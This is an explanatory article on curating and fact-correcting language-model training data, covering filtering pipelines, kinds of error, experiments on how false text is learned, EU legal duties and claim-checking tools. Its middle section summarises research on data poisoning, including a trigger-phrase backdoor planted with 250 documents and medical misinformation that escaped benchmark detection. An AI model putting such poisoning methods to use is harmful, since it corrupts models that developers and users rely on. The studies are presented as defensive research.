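# Curating AI training data and correcting its factual errors

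## What a training corpus is and what counts as an error in it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on text written by people and, increasingly, by other models. The whole collection is its training corpus. Corpora now contain trillions of tokens, the units of text a model processes and predicts, each usually a word or part of one. Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about six trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read them all. Some of that text is false, some is out of date, and some is accurate but misleading. Data curation means choosing and correcting the text to improve the model.

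### From web pages to a corpus

Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that gives away its archive of web pages, collected 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl, or 382 tebibytes before compression. Even that is only a sample of the web, and *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes the organisation's main crawl engineer calling its share "very, very small".

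Many developers don't publish how they build their training data, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process step by step. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the plain text from the HTML, then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages with no English, which left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed duplicates in three passes. The first removed exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the remaining documents. The second removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, and the third cut long repeated strings out of the documents that were left. After this, 9.7 billion documents remained.

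The team then sorted the pages by topic and scored each for quality. To decide how much of each kind to use, they trained many very small models on different mixtures and worked out from the results which proportions did best. They also repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest. The final mix is about 76% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which have mistakes of their own, supply 0.04%. Researchers were still training on this mix a year later (*SwaFlow*, 2026). Newer pipelines differ mostly in order and detail. *CuraWeb* (2026), for example, removes exact copies before most of its filtering, and that step alone reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

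None of the Olmo 3 steps checks whether a page is true. The quality score comes from a small classifier trained on forum explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so a confident but wrong explanation can score well if it resembles a clear one. Among near-copies, the team kept the one the crawler had fetched last. This usually favours an updated page over its older version, but it can keep an outdated copy from another site if the crawler fetched that copy later. Some developers do try to score accuracy directly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model that rates every document for factual accuracy, along with grammar, density of information and several other qualities, but a rating for a whole document does not show which sentence is wrong.

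### What pretraining does with it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. Software joins the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and slices the result into windows of fixed length, 4,096 tokens in *OPEN-1B* (2026). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 1.39 when *p* is 0.25 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5.

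That formula does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose three pages give 1931 as the year a bridge opened and a fourth, otherwise identical, gives 1913. A model that fits the four pages exactly will assign 1913 a probability of one quarter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this problem as "garbage in, garbage out" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They note that large corpora contain many factual errors, which a model that has only been pretrained may reproduce.

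"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that even a model trained on an error-free corpus would make some errors, which limits what curation can achieve. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has rarely seen, but pretraining still pushes it to produce a plausible date. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

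### The smaller datasets that follow

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically a request with a good response. People write some of these examples and models write others, so the set contains mistakes from both. The error rate varies, but carefully built sets also contain errors. *SALUS* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 tasks from BIRD, a test in which each item pairs a question in English with a database query that should answer it. Sixty-eight of the 200 were faulty, and 47 of those were still faulty after the maintainers revised the test in November 2025. BIRD is for testing models, but fine-tuning sets contain the same kind of pairs.

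Preference ratings are the other small dataset. Raters score answers or pick the better of two, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A mistaken rating can therefore affect answers that no person rated. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong ratings at 1.44% in one public dataset and 47.77% in another.

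Part of the second figure is probably disagreement, since raters are unlikely to have made mistakes on almost half of the items. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes mistakes from disagreement. A rater who prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one has made a mistake, but two raters can disagree about whether a detailed answer is too wordy without either being mistaken. Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median rater in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated.

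### Kinds of error

The simplest defect is a false claim, where a claim is a short statement that someone can check on its own. For example, the French text of a 2002 EU directive required employers to keep certain records for "at least one year". The legislators meant two years, and later corrected the text. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found the uncorrected wording in a public dataset of EU law. Because that wording matches the official text as first published, checking the dataset against the original doesn't reveal the error.

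Processing can also introduce errors that no author wrote. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to scans of two papers from the 1950s, in which software had joined words from adjacent columns.

Other claims were true when written but no longer are. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) gives the number of known exoplanets as an example. A 2012 article that gave the correct number for that year is still correct for a reader who can see the date. If text extraction drops the date line, the text becomes a false statement about the present.

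Two documents may contradict each other because one is wrong. *HALoGEN* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a corpus with news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that falsely claim he was born in Kenya. Documents can also appear to contradict each other when both are right. One may give Tbilisi as the capital of Georgia and another Atlanta, because Georgia is both a country and an American state. *ConflictBank* (2024) treats ambiguous words as a cause of conflict separate from misinformation and change over time. This distinction is sensible because deleting either sentence about Georgia would remove a true one.

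A wrong label or answer is an error in how an input is paired with an output. A fine-tuning example that pairs the question "What is 15% of 80?" with the answer 15 teaches bad arithmetic, even though neither the question nor the number is wrong on its own.

An account that misleads with true numbers is harder to catch. Suppose 60% of the people who died of influenza in a town last winter had been vaccinated. An article could report only that figure, under a headline calling the vaccine useless. But if 95% of the town had been vaccinated, unvaccinated people died at nearly thirteen times the rate of vaccinated people. Every number in the article would pass a check, because the error is leaving out the town's vaccination rate. Invalid reasoning from correct facts is a similar error, and in *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) accordingly have a model count invalid reasoning steps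 in each document separately from incorrect factual claims.

Finally, some claims are disputed, such as whether a modest rise in the minimum wage reduces employment. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) draws on a dataset that separates these "disputable" facts from facts that never change and facts that change with time. An editor can replace an outdated claim with the current version, but a disputed claim has no such replacement, so an editor who "corrects" it is taking a side.

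### Falsehoods that are not errors

Plenty of sound text contains false sentences. A novel describes people who never lived. A court report accurately quotes a witness who lied. A history of chemistry sets out the eighteenth-century theory that burning wood releases phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Removing all such text for the sake of accuracy would keep a model from learning about fiction, lying and how scientists revise their theories.

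Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to misinformation. In one of its examples, a post calls the mRNA vaccine "an experimental gene therapy", and another writer has to repeat the phrase to say that the claim is inaccurate. A crude filter will flag both the error and its refutation. Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword search that purged the nonsense term from a corpus would also purge their own article explaining it.

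Whether a sentence counts as an error depends on its context, which can be lost when a document is split into training windows. A sentence stating the phlogiston theory as fact is harmless in a chapter that also explains that chemists abandoned the theory, but it is false on its own. A 10,000-token chapter takes up at least three windows of 4,096 tokens, so the sentence and the explanation may never appear in the same window.

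### Facts and judgements

All the defects described so far concern facts. A factual (or descriptive) statement is about how things are or were, while a normative one is about how they ought to be, or whether something was good, cruel, fair or excusable. "The captain threw the sick overboard" is factual, and "he had no right to" is normative. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, and many philosophers conclude from this that descriptive statements alone never entail a moral one.

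The ledger of a slave ship may record the number of people aboard, the deaths and the auction prices without a single mistake. A human reader recognises the horror of what it records. A model trained to predict the ledger learns what usually comes next in such ledgers, most probably another price. The corpus will contain condemnations of slavery elsewhere, and the model may connect them with the ledger. But the ledger itself contains no moral judgement, and fact-checking would not add one.

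A fact-checker can miss approval in the same way, because "a firm and sensible measure" is not a claim that anyone can look up. Developers mostly deal with judgement later, through fine-tuning and preference ratings, which also bring in the raters' disagreements about values. They could instead put judgement in the corpus, next to the facts it concerns.

### Four things to do with a bad passage

Take an invented passage from the anniversary pamphlet of an invented mill:

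> The Halvern strike ended in March 1887, when the owner, Josiah Crake, locked the strikers' families out of their cottages in the snow. Four children died. It was a firm and sensible measure, and the mill was running again within the week.

Suppose the burial register shows that the children died in March 1878. The passage then has a wrong date and an approving account of a cruel act. An editor has four options: filter the passage (leave it out); change its wording; label it with a source, date or reliability tag; or add normative context, which is material on how a reader should judge the act. Changing the wording can mean correcting only the false claim or having a model rewrite the whole document.

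| Operation | What reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Filter | Nothing. |
| Change the wording, by correction | The same passage with "1878" for "1887". |
| Change the wording, by rewriting | "In March 1878 Josiah Crake ended the Halvern strike by evicting the strikers' families during snow. Four children died. The mill reopened within a week." |
| Label | "Source: company pamphlet. Reliability: low." Then the passage, unchanged. |
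| Add normative context | The passage, unchanged. Then: "Shutting children out in the snow to break a strike was cruel, and a quick return to work does not excuse it." |

Filtering out the pamphlet removes the wrong date and the praise, but also the mention of the four children. If the pamphlet is the only account of Halvern on the web, a model trained on the filtered corpus will have no information about Halvern. Correcting the pamphlet fixes the date but leaves the praise, which could be even more persuasive in a passage that is factually accurate.

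The rewritten version is slightly misleading, although it looks best at first. It has the right year and no praise, but it has no condemnation either, and "evicting" suggests a legal procedure that the pamphlet never mentions. A model that rephrases everything introduces small shifts like this, and readers can't spot them without the original.

The label leaves the text intact and adds a reason to doubt it, but does not supply the correct year, 1878. A more specific label could. For official texts, Gracia proposes a field that points to the published correction, so that whoever builds the dataset can drop the text, replace it or flag it. Normative context supplies the missing judgement but leaves the wrong year, 1887, in the text. Somebody also has to write that judgement. Few people would dispute the one about Crake, but an editor who adds a verdict on the strike itself is making a disputed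 claim.

Editors can combine these operations. Recontextualisation, for instance, means rewriting harmful or sensitive text so that it keeps its information and explains what is wrong or dangerous in it. The simplest combination for the Halvern passage is to correct the year and add the sentence about cruelty. A tool that detects only false claims would flag the year but not the missing sentence.

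## Deciding which errors are worth fixing

A corpus of trillions of tokens contains more false passages than anyone can correct, but many of them do little damage. A model trained on one page with the wrong date for a famous battle and ten thousand pages with the right one will almost always give the right one. An editor therefore needs to know which errors in the data cause errors in the model, and which of those matter.

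### Random and coherent errors

A random error follows no pattern shared with other errors, as when one typist writes 1913 for 1931 and another writes 1934. A coherent error fits a false rule or story that recurs across documents, even if the false statements differ. For example, if a website parses American dates day-first, so that 3/4 becomes 3 April, that one rule will produce hundreds of different wrong dates.

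In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this difference matters by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory answers. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, produces every wrong solution to a given type of problem. Right and wrong solutions are equally common in both versions, so frequency would not lead a model to favour either.

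After training, Krestnikov gave each model a problem and computed the probability of the correct solution and of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written. For random errors there were about twelve of these per problem. The measure is the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%, because half of the solutions in the corpus are correct. This is the null value, which indicates no preference for the truth.

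The largest models in the main experiment had 86 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. These models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the coherent rule. The second figure is below 50% because the rule's wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, it was 49.3%. Training therefore favored correct solutions modestly over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

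One possible explanation is that a model can learn a rule, true or false, and apply it to the next problem, but can't predict a random slip. A further experiment fits this idea. Its corpus contained many different wrong answers, but a digit visible in the problem determined which one appeared, so a model could learn which error to expect. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell to 43% to 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. The models still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular wrong one in the corpus, so they had not simply adopted the false system. They may just have learned the arithmetic less well.

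Studies of contradictory data usually use a pairwise test, which counts how often a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This overstates the effect whenever an error can take several forms. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten wrong ones, it is as likely to be wrong as right, yet the correct solution has a probability of 50% and each wrong one only 5%. For the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons with random errors. That is 37.4 points above chance, while the correct solution's share of the probability is only 9 points above chance.

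Krestnikov made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, and Krestnikov took the increase as evidence about why models favour correct answers. But the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim in the current version.

Random errors still do damage. The 59% share is far below the 99.7% scored by 86-million-parameter models trained on similar problems with no false solutions. When the models had to write their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with the coherent rule got 35.5%.

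When a coherent error and the correct version are not equally common, frequency largely determines which one a model rates more probable. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models with 3.5 million parameters rated the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because one rule gives only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors have less effect than their number suggests. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's share would be 20% based on frequency alone, but it was 36.1% in the 86-million-parameter models. A hundred pages with the same wrong date should therefore do more harm than a hundred pages that each give a different wrong date.

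This evidence is limited because the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the frequency results for coherent errors come from the smallest of them. On the main corpus, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth, although the measure underestimates that preference at those sizes. Almost all the experiments also use mathematics, where rules are exact. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, making the same swaps throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models rated the true paragraph more probable in 46% to 49% of pairs, which agrees with the mathematical result. A matching test of random swaps was uninformative because ordinary prose can be wrong in too many ways to add up.

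One exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The correct solution scored 55.6% against this rule, a result the paper does not fully explain.

### How many copies it takes

If repetition matters, an editor has to decide whether to count the false documents or calculate their share of the corpus. As a corpus grows, the same hundred false pages make up a smaller share of it.

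Research on data poisoning, the deliberate placing of false or harmful material where developers will use it for training, suggests that the number of bad documents matters more than their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' corpora.

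The count also mattered most in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

For ordinary facts, the proportion of false statements in the training data affects how often a model gives false answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained pretrained Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 subjects, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the percentage that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%.

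The difference probably arises because clean documents don't show what should follow a meaningless trigger phrase, so adding more of them hardly dilutes the poisoned ones. But many clean documents identify the cheetah as the fastest land animal, and these compete with any that name a different one. The size of the whole corpus therefore matters little for a false claim, and an editor should instead compare the number of documents that state the claim with the number that state the truth about the same subject. The results from *Layer of Truth* also suggest that the editor needn't find every copy, since a false version that makes up a tenth of the statements has a fairly small effect.

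A single page rarely changes a model's beliefs much. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model with eight billion parameters on 40 false facts. Its measured rate of belief in them was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and only 0.32 with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models typically needed somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to believe a false fact, and that more documents helped instil the least plausible ones. The two experiments used different facts and different tests of belief, so neither establishes how many copies of an error an editor can safely ignore.

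### A small dose of medical misinformation

In medicine, a small number of errors can have serious consequences. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used for training. They replaced a small part of the text with medical misinformation written by a language model. Replacing one in every 100,000 tokens (0.001%) made models more likely to produce harmful medical errors than models trained on the original data.

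The corrupted models did as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical language models. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the lead researcher works, describes this as unexpected. A plausible reason is that these benchmarks ask a fixed set of exam-style questions across medicine. Misinformation about a few topics may affect only a handful of the questions, and a model can pick the right option from a list yet still give bad advice in its own words. Churina and colleagues found that false statements in training made their models worse at commonsense reasoning but left their scores on alignment tests largely unchanged. A developer therefore can't conclude from a good overall score that the corpus is sound.

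Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's output and leaving the corpus unchanged. Their program compares the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations such as which drug treats which disease, and flags those that don't match. Its recall, the share of harmful content it flagged, was 91.9%.

The team also reports an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of flagged items that are wrong, in the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Solving for *P* gives about 80%, so about one in five flagged items wasn't wrong. The program also missed about one in twelve harmful statements. It is useful as a safety net, but those misses are a good reason to correct the training data as well. A graph also can't be used to check a claim about a relation it doesn't contain.

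### What clean data cannot fix

Even if every statement in the corpus were true, a model would still make some errors, such as getting wrong a birthday that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues explain why correcting the corpus doesn't prevent these errors.

Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. It uses the fraction of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Here that fraction is 200/1,000, so about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. The model can only guess among 365 days for those people, and it will nearly always be wrong.

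The theorem makes this exact. Let *s* be the fraction of training examples that are the only one for their question, and *N* the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The term with *N* becomes negligible in a very large corpus. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. It is usually small after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*, so the bound is close to the best possible.

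Their general proof links writing to the yes-or-no task of judging whether a statement is true. A language model can serve as a classifier for this task if we accept as true any statement to which it gives more than a set probability. The model's rate of writing falsehoods is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. When facts follow no pattern, the classifier is wrong about half the time on people it has never encountered, so the model's own statements about them are wrong nearly all the time.

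A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining pushes it to match its training text, and a model that always gave that answer would no longer do so. After pretraining, developers can teach a model to admit ignorance, although most benchmarks give that answer no more credit than a wrong one and so reward guessing. Otherwise, the only way to fix these errors is to add documents containing the missing facts, because correcting the existing documents won't supply them.

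Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) go further in *PretrainRL*, tracing factual errors mainly to the uneven frequency of true statements and playing down the role of false ones. In their example, a corpus describes Brand A's shoes as red 1,000 times as often as it describes Brand B's as blue. Both descriptions are true, but the red shoes dominate the average loss that training minimises. A model may therefore ignore the brand and learn P(colour | shoes), the probability of a colour given only that the items are shoes, instead of P(colour | brand, shoes). It will then call Brand B's shoes red, although no document does.

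They advise against rebalancing the corpus, which they think could introduce new biases. Their method first has the model produce several likely answers to a factual question and picks out the wrong ones. Further training then makes those answers less likely and the correct one more likely. On PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, from 13.1% to 37.7%. Ordinary further training raised it only to 30.0%, so making the wrong answers less likely probably added to the gain. The difference was larger for Llama3-8B. Ordinary further training reduced its accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the new method raised it to 50.2%.

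These results are good evidence that a common wrong answer can displace a rare right one, but weak evidence that false text is a minor cause, because Liu and colleagues never varied the amount of false text. Their method would lower the probability of "red" whether the model had learned it from a false page about Brand B or from true pages about Brand A. The two causes can also operate together, because a model can easily replace a rarely stated fact with either a falsehood about the same subject or a true statement about a more popular one.

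*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) has some direct evidence on rarity. It tests whether models recall both accounts of a fact when two verified accounts conflict. When the number of documents supporting the less reported account was one standard deviation higher, models recalled both accounts 15 percentage points more often. Developers rarely disclose their corpora, so the document counts come from a sample of the web, and the result is a correlation with an estimate of what the models trained on.

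*Layer of Truth* seems to conflict with this, since it found that familiar and concrete facts shifted more under false training than specialised ones did. This suggests that well-known facts aren't automatically safe. But the additional training consisted only of the test statements, without the many true statements about familiar subjects that a normal corpus contains.

### Legal duties to correct errors

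The law can require a correction that would make almost no difference to the model. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. This wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The Commission's first proposal required error-free data without the qualification "to the best extent possible", a standard that no large dataset could meet. The Commission's summary of the article still omits the qualification, but the summary has no legal force.

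The article's mention of purpose matters for ranking errors. A wrong year for the Halvern strike would hardly affect a tool that screens loan applications, but a wrong record of who repaid a loan would affect it. The article also treats cleaning and updating the data as part of a provider's data governance and requires the provider to identify gaps that prevent compliance.

The duty falls on providers, which are mainly the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own names. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. Article 10 clearly applies to the examples a company uses to fine-tune a hiring tool. It is less clear how far the article applies to the pretraining corpus of the underlying language model, because the Act regulates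 general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

Providers now have longer to comply with the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

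The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to keep that data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, judging accuracy by what they use the data for. The principle isn't limited to high-risk systems.

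The GDPR covers only information about living people. Josiah Crake, the mill owner in the invented pamphlet, would have no claim under it, but a living nurse could object to a page falsely reporting that she had lost her licence. That page may be the only one that mentions her, so an editor who ranked errors by number of copies would put it near the bottom of the list. Correcting it in the corpus would help only with models trained afterwards, and an existing model could keep repeating the accusation.

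### A ranking rule

An editor can rank false claims by the harm they would do if a model repeated them, how many documents repeat them, how coherent the false versions are, and how rarely the truth appears elsewhere. One rough way to combine these is:

priority = *h* × *f* / (*f* + *t* + *k*)

Harm, *h*, runs from 1 to 10. The number *f* counts the documents that support the same false version or follow the same false rule, and *t* counts those that state the truth. Coherence affects the score through *f*, because fifty pages with the same wrong year have an *f* of 50, while fifty pages with different wrong years are fifty separate claims, each with an *f* of 1. The constant *k* keeps a single false page from scoring highly just because no other page covers its subject. The examples below use invented counts and set *k* at 50.

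| False claim | *h* | *f* | *t* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two medicines are safe to take together, when they aren't | 10 | 40 | 0 | 4.4 |
| A wrong dose for a children's medicine | 10 | 200 | 300 | 3.6 |
| Napoleon was unusually short | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| The Halvern strike ended in 1887 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| A mistyped year for a famous battle | 1 | 5 | 20,000 | 0.0002 |

The false claim about the two medicines comes first because no page in the corpus contradicts it, even though the wrong dose appears on five times as many pages. Deleting the 40 pages that make the claim would remove the falsehood but leave the model with no information about the combination. Adding 100 accurate pages without deleting the false ones would lower the score from 4.4 to 2.1, and doing both would be better still.

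The formula is a rule of thumb, and its weakest part is *k*. Experiments have needed between a hundred and several thousand documents to implant a false fact, so an editor should try several values and see whether the order changes. Harm is also a matter of judgement. It should include bad decisions as well as false answers, because models in the Australian bushfire experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) kept making wrong decisions based on a false figure after they had almost stopped repeating it.

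Legal duties need separate treatment. With *h* at 10, the page about the nurse scores only 0.2, less than the myth about Napoleon, but the GDPR may still require the developer to correct the page.

The counts should reflect what the model will train on. A pipeline that repeats its highest-scoring pages, as the Olmo 3 team's did, also repeats any falsehoods on them, so a page that appears five times in the final mix counts five times. Pages that quote a false claim to refute it belong in *t*, so reliable counts require a method that distinguishes pages asserting the claim from pages denying it.

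## Finding false statements in text

Software does most of the searching for false statements, usually in the same order. It splits documents into claims, discards those that can't be checked, retrieves evidence for the rest, and checks whether that evidence supports or contradicts each claim. It then gives each result a confidence score and sends the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

### Splitting documents into claims

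Checkers work on single claims because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. A page about the stimulus can't confirm or refute the unemployment figure, and a search for the whole sentence may find no evidence about either claim.

The invented Halvern pamphlet contains several claims, including that the strike ended in March 1887, that Josiah Crake locked the families out, and that four children died. The software should discard the pamphlet's praise for the lockout. Meng and colleagues' prompt for marking errors in pretraining documents excludes opinions, vague generalisations and most statements that were once true. It also limits the list to errors the model is confident about, because "False positives are worse than false negatives". In *Rethinking the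 Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model revise 1,913 claims to make them checkable, but human annotators still found that 9.1% were opinions or other statements that can't be true or false.

"Four children died" is factual, but no one can check it without knowing which children. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore rewrites each checkable sentence to make sense on its own before splitting it into claims, and stops if the text doesn't supply the missing context. *TriQua* (2026) checks for missing context after extraction. A model is given only the extracted claim and lists any words that refer to something outside it, such as "other conferences". If the source explains those words, the claim fails, because the extraction should have included the explanation.

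Restoring context can also spread an error. If the software expands the claim to "Four children died in the Halvern lockout of March 1887", the wrong year makes two claims false instead of one, and a program that deletes false claims would also delete the fact that four children died. Marking only the wrong words, as Niwa and colleagues' annotators did, would confine the error to "1887".

How a system splits claims also affects how well it can check them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares two methods. One forces every claim into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), which can break a short claim into fragments too vague to check. The other lets the number of parts vary with the claim, which avoids the worst cases.

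### Finding evidence

A model can judge a claim from memory, but its memory comes from a corpus that also contains errors. Niwa and colleagues measured how much evidence helps. They took claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and asked six models whether each claim was supported, refuted or impossible to decide. From memory, the models had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts) between 0.44 and 0.60. When given the passage that settled the claim, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77. When they had to find that passage among as many as ten web pages, the weakest fell to 0.46, barely better than from memory, while the best still reached 0.71.

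To collect the pages, the researchers had a model turn each claim into search keywords, then kept only results from 1,397 approved domains, mostly run by public bodies, news organisations and companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict. Excluding them makes sense in a test, but an editor cleaning a corpus should use such sites.

Even with this search, the annotators couldn't reach a verdict on 29.2% of the claims, although all but two had at least one candidate page. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, reports that 28.2% of one group of subjects had no usable web evidence. A claim without evidence may still be true, and a checker that treats such claims as false will mostly remove facts about obscure subjects. A structured database, such as the biomedical graph Alber and colleagues used, gives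 clearer evidence but covers fewer claims.

Agreement between two pages is weak evidence if one copied the other. Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, describes ChatGPT objecting to the statement that *People* magazine had placed the actor Chris Pratt second on a list of the sexiest men alive. The magazine doesn't appear to have numbered its list, but the news article that Wikipedia cited does say he came second, so a checker that relied on the citation would have accepted the claim. Other editors replied that websites often copy Wikipedia, including its mistakes. A checker that searches the web can therefore end up confirming a Wikipedia error with copies of it, so it should count independent sources rather than all the pages that agree.

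### Judging a claim in context

The text around a claim can change its meaning. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions between clauses in workplace policies, where one clause often gives a rule and the next gives an exception. Given only the two clauses being compared, GPT-5.1 correctly identified 81 of 100 planted contradictions in a local government's policies and wrongly flagged 29 other pairs. With five clauses of context on each side, it identified 76 and wrongly flagged only 5.

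In Niwa and colleagues' experiment, however, showing the models the whole answer that a claim came from greatly reduced the scores of the four smaller models, though not of the two commercial ones. One small model went from calling 54% of claims supported to 93%, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. The difference is probably that an exception clarifies what a rule means, while a fluent answer only makes its own claims sound plausible. A checker should use the surrounding text to work out what a claim means and outside evidence to decide whether it is true.

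Claims can also become outdated. One of the Wikipedia articles in Bayer's test described a quasar as the most distant known, although astronomers had since found others farther away. Niwa and colleagues give every claim a reference date and judge it by the evidence available then, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change. Stating the date in the prompt significantly changed the scores of only three of the six models, so a checker may also need to restrict the evidence by date. The fair reference date for a web page is the day it was written, but text extraction may not have preserved that date.

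### Checking a corpus against itself

Where outside evidence is scarce, software can look for statements in the corpus that contradict each other. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, did this for the English Wikipedia, which many developers train on. By their definition, a claim *f* from a corpus *C* is inconsistent if some set of documents *E* within *C* refutes it:

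inconsistent(*C*, *f*) = true if there is an *E* ⊆ *C* such that *E* refutes *f*

Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first good piece of evidence, but finding inconsistencies within a corpus requires searching further. For example, one Wikipedia article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker that stopped at the first article would miss the contradiction. To establish that a claim is consistent with the corpus, it would in principle have to search the whole corpus.

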